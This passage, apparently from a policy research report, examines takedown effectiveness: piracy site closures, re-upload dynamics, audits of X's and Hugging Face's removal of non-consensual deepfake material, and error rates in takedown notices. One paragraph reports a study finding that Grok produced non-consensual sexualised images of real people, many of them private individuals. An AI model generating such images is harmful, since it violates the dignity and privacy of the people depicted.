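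So closing a single site can move some people to legal services while sending more of them to other pirate sites. MegafilmesHD may have been unusually hard to replace, since it had a convenient Portuguese interface and specialised in films with Portuguese subtitles or dubbing. After it closed, men and professionals were more likely to turn to other pirate sites, women were more likely to cut back, and students and unemployed people were the least likely to take up Netflix. The move to rival sites was strongest at first and then weakened a little, perhaps because people tried several sites before settling on one.

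| Intervention | Comparison | Main result | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of kino.to, Germany, 2011 | Users in three other countries | Piracy down 27% among its users and 4.5% across Germany; no clear rise in legal viewing | About six months |
| Closure of Megaupload, 2012 | Countries where fewer people used it | Studios' digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% | 18 weeks |
| Block of The Pirate Bay, Britain, 2012 | Lighter users of the site | More visits to other pirate sites; no lasting rise in legal viewing | Three months |
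| Block of 19 sites, Britain, 2013 | Lighter users of the sites | Visits to paid streaming up 8% | Three months |
| Block of 53 sites, Britain, 2014 | Lighter users of the sites | Visits to paid streaming up 7–12% | Three months |
| Closure of MegafilmesHD, Brazil, 2015 | Lighter users and non-users | Visits to rival pirate streaming sites up 20%, to Netflix up 6% | Three months |

All the rows except the first come from overlapping teams connected to a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher said that once he has the studios' data for a project, he can publish the results whether or not the studios like them. The same researchers also reported that the 2012 block failed and that the Brazilian closure sent people to other pirates,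 neither of which helps the film industry's case. But the finding that closing many sites works better than closing one rests largely on their work, and an independent replication would make it more convincing.

### Taking down files one at a time

Closing a whole site is a much blunter measure than answering notices about particular files. Lauinger, Szydlowski and colleagues (2013) studied the use of such notices in *Clickonomics*. They collected links from two websites that listed newly pirated films, series, music and software, and repeatedly checked whether 1.4 million of the linked files were still available on 50 file hosts. Nearly everything the two sites listed was infringing, so copyright owners could have had almost all of it removed.

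At most of the hosts for which Lauinger and colleagues published survival curves, over half of the links still worked after 30 days. Deletions were most frequent in the first three to five days, probably because copyright owners' agents were sending notices, and then slowed. Some hosts deleted more files later, but many of those files had probably expired under the host's own rules. Hosts don't publish their reasons for deleting files, so the researchers could not separate expiry from removal after a notice. They also had no comparison group to show how long the files would have lasted without notices.

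A film could stay available after losing many of its links. In March 2012 the typical title on one of the sites had 43 alternative links. If notices removed 95% of the copies within a month, which is far better than the hosts managed, and each copy's fate was independent of the rest, the chance that all 43 had gone would be 0.95^43, or about 11%. With two copies it would be about 90%. Real removals aren't independent, since an agent who finds the page can report every link on it, but the comparison shows how much the number of copies matters.

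Stricter rules at one host reduced uploads to that host. New uploads to Rapidshare fell sharply in June 2010, when it stopped rewarding people whose files attracted downloads. Uploads to Hotfile fell in February 2011, when it began deleting the accounts of repeat infringers. Other hosts replaced Rapidshare and Hotfile on the sites that listed the links. Uploaders had nearly 300 hosts to choose from, and anyone could buy the software to start another for about $200. Similarly, if Hugging Face closed the few hundred accounts that store files for the mirror archive, it could expect to host far fewer of those files, but some of them would turn up elsewhere.

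### How many copies stay online

If people keep uploading a removed file, the number of copies online depends on how often they do it and how long each copy lasts:

average number of live copies = re-uploads per week × average weeks each copy stays up

Queueing theorists call this Little's law. Suppose people re-upload a model 10 times a week and the host removes each copy after two days. Each week's uploads then spend a total of 20 days online, so about 3 copies (20 ÷ 7) are online at any moment. If each copy lasts 150 days instead, the number online rises to about 214 (1,500 ÷ 7) over the first 150 days.

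The time in the formula runs from the upload, not from the notice. If nobody reports a copy for the first 30 days, a host that acts within 48 hours of a notice can still leave it up for 32 days. At 10 re-uploads a week, that means about 46 live copies. Finding copies sooner would reduce that number far more than halving the host's response time, which would remove only one or two.

A few copies that nobody finds can also make up most of those online. If nine copies in ten disappear after two days and the tenth lasts 150 days, the average is 16.8 days, which gives 24 live copies, about 21 of them long-lasting. A host could truthfully report that it removes 90% of re-uploads within two days while the model remained easy to get.

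Even an average of 3 copies online is a poor result for the person depicted, because someone who wants the file needs only one. If the re-uploads arrive at random times, at least one copy will be online about 94% of the time.

The formula treats the re-upload rate as fixed, although each download gives another person a file they could re-upload. If each live copy attracted 50 downloads a week and one downloader in 500 later re-uploaded it, a copy that lasted two days would lead to 0.03 new copies on average, and the chain would soon die out. A copy that lasted ten weeks would lead to one new copy, and one that lasted 150 days would lead to about two, so the number of copies would grow. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones for likeness models, but they show why removing the first copy quickly could matter more than the formula implies.

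Quick removal loses much of this advantage once many people have the file. Users had downloaded the average likeness model on Civitai hundreds of times before the ban, and anyone who kept a copy could upload it again years later. A removal may even prompt people to re-upload. Lauinger and colleagues describe a service for pirates that automatically uploaded a file again whenever a host deleted it.

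The formula also doesn't account for where the copies are. Three copies on a popular hub with a search box may reach more people than 214 copies in places that hardly anyone visits.

### Deepfake sites

MrDeepFakes, then the best-known website for deepfake pornography, closed in early May 2025. According to a notice on the site, an essential service provider had permanently withdrawn, data had been lost and the site would not reopen. If the data really were lost, the closure resembled Megaupload's more than kino.to's, because the site's own copies of the deepfakes were lost too, but it affected only one site.

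Nobody seems to have published a measurement of where those users went. Anyone measuring it now would also have to separate the effect of the closure from that of Civitai's ban in the same month.

US authorities seized deepfake sites in 2026, and no study of displacement seems to exist for those seizures either. The piracy research suggests that seizing servers should do more than seizing only a domain name, which leaves the files where they were and lets the operator reopen at a new address. After a server seizure, somebody has to collect and upload the material again. Seizing several sites at once should also do more than seizing them one by one, if people who look for deepfakes behave like people who look for films.

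Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by counting new posts and visits on a fixed list of rival sites every week, starting before a seizure, to see how much of the closed site's activity reappeared there. Following individual users, as the piracy studies did, would be better still, but a company that sells browsing records may not want to supply them for this purpose.

### How far the comparison with piracy holds

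Likeness models are much easier to preserve than films. Even if Civitai's likeness models averaged 200 megabytes, the whole collection would have taken up about 7 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive. Megaupload held over 3,000 times as much. Danaher and colleagues think that closing a host works partly because its contents are expensive to replace, which is hardly true of likeness models. A hobbyist can also quickly remake a lost likeness model, which pirates can't do with a lost film.

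Authorities could also curb piracy by targeting its income. File hosts sold subscriptions and advertising, and some paid uploaders, so uploads dropped when the payments stopped. The people who moved Civitai's models to Hugging Face seem to have been mostly volunteers, so ending rewards would not have discouraged them.

The lack of a paid legal substitute affects the comparison in two ways. First, some of the pirates who gave up went to Netflix, but nobody sells a lawful sexual model of an actress who never agreed to it, so a user who can't find the model may turn to an image editor instead. Second, a film studio gains only when a former pirate pays, while the person depicted gains whenever somebody gives up. Aguiar and colleagues considered the kino.to seizure largely ineffective, partly because legal viewing did not rise. A 27% fall in the use of likeness models would help the people they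 depict, provided that the users did not just switch to editors.

Demand for likeness models is also much smaller than for pirated films. Users download about half a million likeness models from Civitai each month, while Megaupload and its sister site had 24 million monthly visitors. Hundreds of file hosts depended on film piracy's enormous audience, and likeness models may never attract enough users to support so many. Watching a pirated film also takes only a few clicks, whereas using an adapter means installing software or finding a site that will run it. If the British blocks worked because finding and learning to use alternatives took effort, that effort could discourage a larger share of casual users of likeness models.

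Piracy is a poor guide to models of obscure people, because every film in these studies had an audience of strangers. Suppose someone re-uploads a model of a private woman once a year. If the host removes it within two days, it is online for at most two days a year. If nobody notices it for 150 days, it is online for five months, so she still depends on somebody finding it. The person most likely to re-upload it is the one who made it, such as the former classmate in the earlier example, and he may do so every week out of spite. Because the re-upload rate then depends on one man, closing his accounts or taking him to court would help her more than having the host remove the model a day sooner.

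## What hosts do when researchers and journalists report something

Researchers have tested how hosts treat notices by sending them complaints about pictures and texts and recording what happened. The results differed, mostly because the notices relied on different laws. One platform ignored every complaint about non-consensual nudity, while internet providers removed lawful texts at the request of invented complainants. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on a model hub. The closest equivalent is a list of links that journalists sent to Hugging Face.

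### Fifty nude images on X

Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, compared two ways of reporting the same images on X, formerly Twitter. They generated nude images of five women who do not exist and posted each image from ten new accounts, making 50 posts. They then reported 25 posts as copyright infringement and 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules prohibited. They filed the reports from five more accounts, one for each invented woman.

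X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within about 13 to 25 hours, with an average of 20.3 hours. It removed none of the 25 images in the nudity group in three weeks and never answered those complaints. X also suspended all five accounts that had posted the images in the copyright group. It did not penalize the five accounts in the nudity group, although its policy promised immediate and permanent suspension for people who post such images.

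The difference is too large to be an accident, but the 50 reports were not independent decisions. X removed all the reported copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it probably handled each complainant's reports together. If each woman counts as one decision, each group had five, and a result of five out of five against none out of five would still occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. But none out of five is a poor estimate of X's usual removal rate, which could have been as high as about 50%.

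Qiwei Li, the lead author, gave the University of Michigan's news service her interpretation of the result: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). This is the most natural reading, since X risked losing its protection from copyright liability if it ignored a valid copyright notice and risked almost nothing if it ignored the other kind. But the two routes also differed in other ways. A copyright complainant had to give a street address, link to the original picture and make a formal legal statement, which may have made her more credible. When the researchers tried a brief copyright message in a pretest, X asked for more information and didn't remove the picture. So the audit shows that only the copyright route worked, but it doesn't prove that fear of a lawsuit was the reason.

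The nudity complaints may also have been harder to judge than many real ones. X allows consensual adult content, and the researchers had tagged the posts as pornography, so a moderator had only the complainant's word that she objected. The posts had a median of seven views in three weeks, and X may deal with popular posts first. All five invented women were young and white. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 13 real victims, found that platforms responded inconsistently, which suggests that a removal rate of zero is unusual.

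In a pretest relevant to staydown, the researchers posted the same picture twice and reported one copy. X left the other copy up, whether it came from the same account or a different one, so a victim using the successful copyright route would have had to find and report every copy herself. X also forwarded the whole copyright complaint to the person who had posted the picture, and a real complaint would have included the victim's name and address.

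#### The ethics of the audit

Asking a platform's moderators for consent before an audit would spoil it. The university's review board classified the study as outside its rules because it technically involved no human subjects, which Qiwei and colleagues regard as a sign that such boards aren't enough. The researchers used facial recognition software and reverse image searches to check that the faces didn't resemble real people. They didn't promote the posts, and they chose X over Reddit because Reddit relies on volunteer moderators, who would have had to look at the images.

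Their use of copyright law is harder to defend. US copyright law does not protect a picture with no human author, and the complainants were fictional, so the 25 copyright claims were false. The researchers argue that audits sometimes have to break a platform's rules, and that 25 claims added almost nothing to the more than 150,000 that X received in a year. This addresses the concern about moderators' time, but does not justify making false legal statements. Anyone who repeats the study on a model hub should find a way to do it without false claims.

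### What has changed since the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect

When Qiwei and colleagues ran their audit, no federal law set a deadline for removing intimate images. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove them. Two teams examined the new reporting channels' forms and policies around that date, but neither measured removals.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. By the last check, all but Apple had some way to report synthetic intimate images. X had added an option that names the Act. Other forms were harder to use. Bluesky's required an account, and Snapchat's app had no option specific to deepfakes.

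Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, went through the reporting process on seven platforms between February and May 2026. Most kept reported images visible during review. X's rules still referred to pictures "taken or appear to be taken" without consent and did not mention created pictures, which leaves a moderator some room to reject a complaint about a deepfake.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 audit since the deadline, so it isn't known whether X now removes what people report through the new option. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) sampled about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had produced an image on X. About 3% produced a sexualised picture of a real person without consent, and nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals. Images from another 1,436 conversations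 had become unavailable. Either the users or X could have deleted them, so watching a platform from outside can't replace sending it notices.

Platforms' own figures are not much help either. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or grant, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged them on the day of the deadline to do so voluntarily. The FTC accepts complaints about platforms that have no removal process, but complaints can't show what share of requests succeed. In the EU, where platforms must report such numbers, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared platforms' transparency reports with their submissions to the EU's public database, which should describe the same removals. For removals that followed a notice, Snapchat and LinkedIn had reported far more to the database than in their transparency reports,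 while Pinterest and YouTube had reported far more in their transparency reports.

### A list of links for Hugging Face

In July 2025, more than a week after 404 Media reported on the models copied from Civitai to Hugging Face, Transformer found that they were still available. Shortly before publishing its own article, Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every model it had reviewed. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some of them, but several that the article described were still up. One was a video model of an actress, and its description referred to a film she had made when she was 15.

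Hugging Face had also left the main uploaders' accounts open. Transformer briefly searched further and found many more models on those accounts clearly meant for deepfake pornography. It planned to send the company those links too. A spokeswoman said that Hugging Face was always working to identify material that broke its rules, and invited people to report it on the site or by email. She did not say whether the company searched for such models itself or why it hadn't acted on 404 Media's story.

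The order of events suggests that exact addresses matter. Transformer saw no removals after a public accusation that didn't include a list, but it saw some within days after Hugging Face received one. The list arrived at about the same time as a critical article, though, so the publicity may have had as much effect as the addresses. Hugging Face might also have removed the same models that week without any report, and Transformer had no comparison group of similar models that it had found but not reported.

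Transformer didn't publish how many addresses it sent or how many models disappeared, so the case doesn't give a removal rate. The complaint also didn't come from anyone the models depicted. A woman who writes about a model of herself can say with authority that she never consented, but she can't threaten the company with a news story, so she might do better or worse than Transformer did.

Hugging Face can't easily blame its incomplete response on detection, since it had the links and the models broke its published rules. Its moderators may have needed more than a few days, or they may have judged the files one by one and found some ambiguous. If they had looked at the accounts behind the links, they would have found the other models themselves.

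### Providers that removed lawful texts

Researchers had earlier studied the opposite mistake by sending hosts baseless complaints. For *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace* (2004), Ahlert, Marsden and Yung put part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites in 2003, one with a British internet provider and one with an American one. The book had been out of copyright for decades. According to EDRi's *Study* (2004), a news item from a European network of digital rights groups, the page opened by stating that the text was freely available. The researchers then complained on behalf of an invented copyright owner.

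The British provider took the page down. The American provider followed a standard procedure and apparently never looked at the text. It asked for the statement that US copyright law requires, part of which is made under penalty of perjury, and the researchers stopped there because they would have had to lie. With only one provider in each country, the test can't show how common either response was. It suggests that a formal requirement can stop a false complaint even if nobody at the host reads the material, at least when the complainant is unwilling to commit perjury.

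Nas ran a larger version with ten companies in the Netherlands for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom (*The Multatuli Project*, 2004). She used an 1871 text by Multatuli, a Dutch author who died in 1887, and again the page stated that the work was in the public domain. Six of the companies sold or gave away internet access, three hosted business websites and one was a cable company, according to EDRi's *7 of 10 NL providers remove public domain text* (2004). Each received a complaint from a free Hotmail address in the name of an invented society.

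Seven of the ten providers removed the text, one of them within three hours, according to Boing Boing's *HOWTO censor the net with a Hotmail account* (2004). The other three left it up. Only one provider pointed out that the copyright had expired. Another asked for proof that the society existed and that the complainant could act for it. EDRi reported that the third left the text up because it ignored all four emails. With only ten providers tested, the share of all providers that would have complied could have been anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

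In 2011 Rishabh Dara sent deliberately flawed takedown notices to seven online companies in India for the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation there. Six of them removed material anyway. The government had just started requiring companies to act on complaints about many loosely defined kinds of content. In 2015 India's Supreme Court narrowed those rules so that a company has to act only on an order from a court or the government.

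These tests are between 15 and 23 years old and covered few companies, and many hosts now have specialist staff and software to handle complaints. But the copyright half of the X audit was, in effect, a newer test of the same kind. The complainants didn't exist and had no copyright in the pictures, which showed nobody who could have been harmed. X still granted all 25 requests and suspended the accounts. X couldn't easily have known that the women were invented, so its mistake is more forgivable than failing to recognise a nineteenth-century text on a page that identified it.

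### Why the same host can make both mistakes

X removed every picture after a false copyright claim and left every picture up after a complaint that it should have taken seriously. A simple model shows why a host might do both. Suppose that ignoring a notice has a probability q of costing the host an amount L in penalties or damages, and that removing the material costs it B in lost revenue or annoyed users. A host that cares only about its own costs removes the material if

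q × L > B.

A hobbyist's upload is worth very little to a large platform, perhaps one dollar. If the host risks the TAKE IT DOWN Act's maximum penalty of $53,088 by keeping the upload, removing it is cheaper whenever the chance of that penalty is greater than about 1 in 53,000. If no law backs the complaint, the host has almost nothing to lose by keeping the upload, and it saves itself trouble by doing nothing.

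The formula doesn't include whether the complaint is true, because the host learns that only by checking. Suppose a check costs c and a share f of all notices are false. If the host would otherwise remove everything, checking lets it keep the material in those cases, which is worth f × B per notice. If c is five dollars' worth of a moderator's time and B is one dollar, checking loses money even if every notice is false. The Dutch providers seem to have concluded roughly this.

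The model leaves out reputation, staff who care about victims and the time it takes to remove anything, so it won't predict every decision. For example, Transformer's article probably gave Hugging Face more reason to act, even though it didn't change the law. But the model does explain why larger penalties lead hosts to ignore fewer complaints and make more wrongful removals.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the Act's deadline, fines and immunity for mistaken removals create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries that people will use false reports against transgender people and sex workers who post consensual pictures. Harlan and colleagues think removing first is right for intimate images, because leaving real abuse online does far more harm than temporarily hiding a lawful picture. Their argument depends on the host restoring lawful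 pictures after an appeal, which the Act doesn't require.

In *How Liberty was lost on the internet* (2004), Ahlert objected to leaving such decisions to private companies at all. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a less drastic remedy in *Using Experimental Evidence to Improve Delegated Enforcement* (2022), a laboratory experiment in which participants played hosts and uploaders. Under ordinary notice-and-takedown rules, hosts removed too much and uploaders contested too few removals. The researchers then let uploaders appeal to an independent body and made the host pay for the appeal if the host lost. Uploaders defended lawful material more often, and hosts made fewer wrongful removals.

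In the formula, the fee raises B only for lawful material, so it doesn't reward a host for ignoring valid complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act contains a similar scheme for disputes between users and platforms. Such a scheme may work less well for likeness models, because the players in the experiment, unlike anonymous uploaders, had no identity to protect.

By the same reasoning, a hub may act faster on a false copyright claim than on a true complaint about someone's likeness. A US woman who complains that an adapter reproduces her face relies mainly on the hub's own rules, so L is small. L is large when a rival creator falsely claims that somebody copied his training pictures, because he relies on copyright law.

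### The missing experiment on model hubs

Kamachee and colleagues describe model hubs as bottlenecks in the supply of deepfake tools because a few hubs serve a very large number of users. This concentration also makes hubs practical to test. Researchers would need adapters they can upload without breaking a hub's rules, and complaints that are true.

Hugging Face's consent rule would let researchers test how it responds to a truthful complaint. An adult volunteer in the EU could let them train an adapter on her photographs and publish it with ordinary clothed sample images. The adapter would comply with the rule until she withdrew her consent on a random date. She could then tell Hugging Face that she doesn't want the model to be available. She would have to agree in advance that the researchers would wait up to three weeks for Hugging Face to act before deleting the file themselves. An ethics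 board would need to decide whether this agreement made her complaint misleading.

Researchers would assign each volunteer at random to one of four groups:

| Group | State of consent | What the hub receives |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Withdrawn | Nothing |
| Hub's rule | Withdrawn | The volunteer's complaint, citing the consent rule |
| Hub's rule and law | Withdrawn | The same complaint, with a sentence requesting erasure under the GDPR |
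| Lawful model | Continuing, with a signed statement on the model card | A stranger's report that the model depicts a real person |

The second and third groups differ by one sentence and use the same email address, which avoids the main weakness of the X audit. If the hub removes more models in the third group, the legal demand is almost certainly the reason. The first group shows how many models the hub would have found on its own. The fourth measures over-removal without anyone having to lie, because the stranger's report is accurate and the signed statement answers it.

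This design can't test the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because a notice under the Act has to identify an intimate image and the researchers shouldn't publish any. One group could send copyright notices if the volunteers had taken all the training photographs themselves. But each volunteer would have to believe in good faith that the adapter infringes her copyright, and it's legally doubtful that it does, so the GDPR request is the safer choice.

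The main outcome would be whether the hub had removed the model file within 48 hours, one week and three weeks. Deleting only the sample pictures would not count. The researchers should also record:

- the number of hours until removal;
- any reply to the complainant, and whether the uploader learns who she is;
- any penalty for the uploader's account;
- whether an identical file stays up when a second account posts it after the removal;
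- whether the hub restores a lawful model after an appeal.

#### How many notices it would take

The number of notices depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that the hub removes 50% of models after an ordinary complaint and 80% after one that cites the law. The usual standard is a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number needed in each group is then

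n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.5)²,

where 0.65 is the average of the two rates. This gives about 39 notices per group, or 156 models for all four groups. A more cautious statistical test would need about 45 per group. Detecting a smaller difference, between 50% and 65%, would take about 170.

The calculation assumes that the hub decides on each notice separately. This assumption could easily fail, since X tends to handle one complainant's reports together. If 39 notices came from ten volunteers, the hub might make only ten decisions. The researchers should therefore use one adapter per volunteer, upload each adapter from a separate account, and spread the notices over several months. Even then, moderators might notice dozens of similar complaints about new accounts.

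#### The risk to volunteers

The greatest danger is that an archive or another hub copies an adapter before the first hub removes it, which could leave a model of a volunteer permanently public. Hugging Face lets uploaders approve each download, so the researchers could refuse every request. The page would still be visible, and the hub could still remove it. But moderators may treat a locked file as less urgent, and the experiment would then underestimate how often they act on open files.

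Researchers could avoid the risk by working with people who have already found models of themselves. A victims' helpline or an agency that represents actors could send the complaints its clients want to send anyway and choose at random whether the first message cites a law. If the hub didn't respond within a week, the client would send the other version. Nobody would need to create or upload a model, and the results would concern the files that actually cause harm. Clients whose first message was the less effective version would face some delay, and the researchers couldn't test lawful models or re-uploads this way. Recruiting 78 people for two groups would also be slow, unless an agency with many well-known clients took part.

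## How often real notices remove lawful material

Providers that remove lawful texts for invented complainants may still do little damage if real complainants seldom send bad notices. To study how often they do, researchers have used Lumen, an archive of takedown notices that Google, Twitter and a few other companies chose to publish. In the most direct estimate, 5% of copyright requests about Israeli websites concerned material that was probably lawful. Among requests about pictures from individuals and small businesses, over a third were defective or legally doubtful. Notices about likeness models would probably resemble those requests more than a film studio's complaints about pirated copies, though nobody seems to have counted the errors in notices sent to a model hub.

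Published error rates for takedown notices often mix three problems. A notice has a formal defect if it leaves out something the law requires, such as a description of the copyrighted work. It has a wrong target if the material isn't what the sender says it is. It makes an arguable claim if the copying may be lawful, for example as parody, or if the sender may not have the right to complain. None of these proves that a host removed something lawful. For example, a notice that fails to describe the work can still point to a pirated film.

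### What researchers found in the archive

Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter examined all 876 notices that the archive received between January 2002 and August 2005, when people still wrote most notices by hand. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports that nearly 10% had formal defects and 31% made claims that were open to dispute. Over half concerned disputes between competitors, which suggests that businesses were using copyright to remove each other's pages.

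By 2013 software was sending nearly all the notices. Urban and her later co-authors took a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108 million the archive had received in six months. Each request concerns one item, and a single notice can contain thousands of requests. The researchers and a team of law students compared each request with the page it targeted. In 26% of cases they couldn't examine the material, usually because the page was gone, and they assumed the request was valid unless they had other evidence that it wasn't.

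They found that 28.4% of the requests were questionable. The most common problem, in 15.4% of requests, was a failure to meet the legal requirements, mostly because the request didn't properly identify the work or the material. Another 7.3% targeted possible fair use, the US exception that covers much parody, commentary and teaching, and 2.3% concerned something other than copyright. Only 4.2% clearly had the wrong target. A notice meant to protect the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*, and one for the series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Even these files may have been pirated copies of someone else's work.

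Seng (2021), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, argues that these rates are too high because the researchers could inspect only pages that were still online months later, and lawful pages are more likely to survive. This would be a serious flaw if the researchers had dropped the missing pages from the sample, but they kept them and mostly counted the requests as valid, which lowers the error rate. Google also withheld some of the notices it had rejected, which were presumably worse than average. A more important limitation is that the researchers didn't fully analyse any fair use claim, so some of the requests they called questionable were surely correct. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the data came overwhelmingly from Google, which also helped pay for the study. Urban and colleagues acknowledge both points and say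 that no funder saw the results before publication.

#### Individuals who complain about pictures

Urban and colleagues also examined 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, where most complainants were individuals or small businesses. One European woman, whom they call Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the requests. She was in a dispute over modelling photographs of herself, and most of her requests targeted forum and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening. None of her requests was a proper copyright complaint. She sent nearly a million requests across all of Google's services in six months.

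Excluding her requests, 36.8% of the remaining requests were still questionable. In 15.1%, the complaint wasn't really about copyright. Another 11.6% targeted material that may have been fair use, over half of it on news sites. In 6.1%, the sender appeared in the photograph but may not have owned the copyright.

Some of these people probably had a real grievance and used copyright because it was the only procedure they knew. A law that let them complain about their likeness would make some of their notices valid, so the 36.8% isn't a forecast for likeness models. *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement* (Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, 2018) found the same use of copyright notices on a larger scale. Of 9,890 requests about Israeli websites, 66% didn't concern copyright, and most of those came from a single sender. Many resembled requests Europeans can make under data-protection law, for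 which Google has a separate form.

Of the requests that did concern copyright, at least 88% targeted clear infringement, 5% targeted material that was probably lawful, and the rest were uncertain, according to a summary by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021). Google removed only search results, and in 85% of cases the infringing material was still on the original website. A mistaken notice to a model hub would do more damage because the hub removes the file itself.

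#### Errors that software repeats

Seng used a program to check over three million notices sent to Google from 2011 to 2015. The program could detect missing information but couldn't judge whether a use was lawful. Google's web form requires signatures and legal declarations, so these were almost always present, with an error rate of 0.02% in the earlier data. But 5.5% of notices had at least one complaint that didn't describe the work, and 9.8% had at least one that listed no material to remove. Of the individual complaints, 3.7% didn't describe the work and 5.5% listed no material to remove.

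Software can also repeat one mistake thousands of times. In 2011, 132,299 of NBCUniversal's requests named one of its own employees as the copyright owner, and Google rejected only 2.4% of them. A company working for Microsoft made a similar mistake in 259,731 requests, and Google rejected 1.1% of those. Much of the material was probably pirated, but the low rejection rates suggest that Google seldom checked who owned a work. A hub that checked as little would accept complaints from people who aren't the person a model depicts.

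Google acted on 97.5% of all requests, so most of the questionable ones must have succeeded. Joe Karaganis, one of Urban's co-authors, said in TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* that human senders make more mistakes on average than software does, but that software sends too many requests for anyone to review properly.

| Study | Sample | Formal defect | Wrong target | Arguable claim |
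|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and Quilter | 876 notices, 2002–2005 | Nearly 10% | No separate figure | 31% |
| Urban and colleagues, all services | 1,826 requests, 2013 | 15.4% | 4.2% | 7.3% possible fair use; 2.3% not about copyright |
| Urban and colleagues, Image Search without Miller | About 800 requests, 2013 | 2.9% | No separate figure | 15.1% not about copyright; 11.6% possible fair use; 6.1% doubtful ownership |
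| Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, copyright requests only | About 3,400 requests, 2013 | No separate figure | No separate figure | 5% probably lawful; up to 7% uncertain |
| Seng | Over three million notices, 2011–2015 | 5.5% lacked a description; 9.8% listed no material | Not measured | Not measured |

### How often parodies disappear

Erickson and Kretschmer (2018), in *This Video is Unavailable*, followed 1,839 music parodies on YouTube and found that copyright owners had 32.9% of them taken down over four years. If the risk was constant, a parody had roughly a one in ten chance of removal each year. An archive of notices can't show how likely a lawful work is to be removed, because it contains only the works that somebody complained about.

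The 32.9% isn't an error rate either, because some parodies do infringe copyright. But the removals don't look like the result of careful legal judgment. In *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability* (2019), the same researchers, Erickson and Kretschmer, report that skilfully made and popular parodies were more likely to survive, and that owners of rock music were more tolerant than owners of pop or hip hop. Britain's legal exception for parody didn't seem to deter complaints. Parodies that used the original recording were more likely to be removed, probably because YouTube's matching software recognises recordings. A related study of the same videos attributed about five times as many removals to that software as to individual complaints. The 32.9% therefore reflects automatic filtering more than notice-and-takedown.

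Erickson and Kretschmer reviewed 20 years of such research and concluded that abuse of takedown notices is real but probably overstated. That seems fair for piracy, where most targets are obvious copies. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society adds that many of the researchers were particularly interested in free expression, and that there is much less evidence about valid notices that hosts ignore.

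### How rarely uploaders object

Uploaders hardly ever send counter-notices, which would otherwise reveal many wrongful removals. Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Only one service received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of notices. One copyright owner sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two exposed the owner's administrative mistakes, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian pirate sites that didn't expect the owner to sue them there.

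Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren found no counter-notices. But US law doesn't require a search engine to tell a website's owner that it has removed a link, so many owners may not have known.

Uploaders who know they can file a counter-notice have good reasons not to. They risk a lawsuit, and even a successful counter-notice usually leaves the material offline for at least ten days. The complainant also learns the uploader's address. One service told Urban and colleagues that allegedly abusive ex-husbands had filed copyright complaints about their ex-wives' pictures to find out where the women lived.

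In a 2019 survey by Jon Penney, only 34% of 1,296 people said they would contest a removal they believed was mistaken, and women were less willing than men. In a French government survey published in 2020, 58% of people who had had an upload blocked had challenged the most recent block. Of those challenges, 56% succeeded, so at least 32% of the most recent blocks (0.58 × 0.56) were reversed. Some reversals may have happened because the copyright owner didn't reply, so not every reversal proves the block was a mistake. The French figures come from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's summary and cover blocks by platforms in general, where an appeal may take only a few clicks. If so, uploaders object much more often when objecting is easy and doesn't require a formal legal statement.

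#### More recent evidence

All the hand-checked samples date from 2013 or earlier, but the same kinds of error have continued. In *A First-Hand Look at the Messy Underbelly of DMCA 512(c) Takedowns*, Goldman (2026) describes his own experience of a mistaken notice. He thinks that many senders lack adequate checks and that most uploaders in his position would not have sent a counter-notice. Pixel Envy's *Automated Copyright Takedown Requests Are the Bane of the Civilized Web* discusses a 404 Media report about companies that send notices for OnlyFans creators. The companies' software got unrelated pages removed from Google's search results. The same creators may hire these companies to look for models fine-tuned to reproduce them.

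Heavy penalties don't always make hosts remove everything. A 2017 German law set large fines for social networks that failed to remove obviously illegal posts. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21% of the posts reported under it, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%, according to Erickson and Kretschmer's review. These rates are far below Google's 97.5% for copyright, though they don't show whether the decisions were right. Hosts may reject more notices when they have to judge what each post means.

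An archive like Lumen would be harder to build for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because a public copy of a request could identify the victim and lead people to the images. In the EU, platforms must report how many removals they reverse after a complaint, but these figures leave out uploaders who didn't complain. They would be more useful if regulators also had someone check a random sample of uncontested removals.

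### What a mistaken notice against a model looks like

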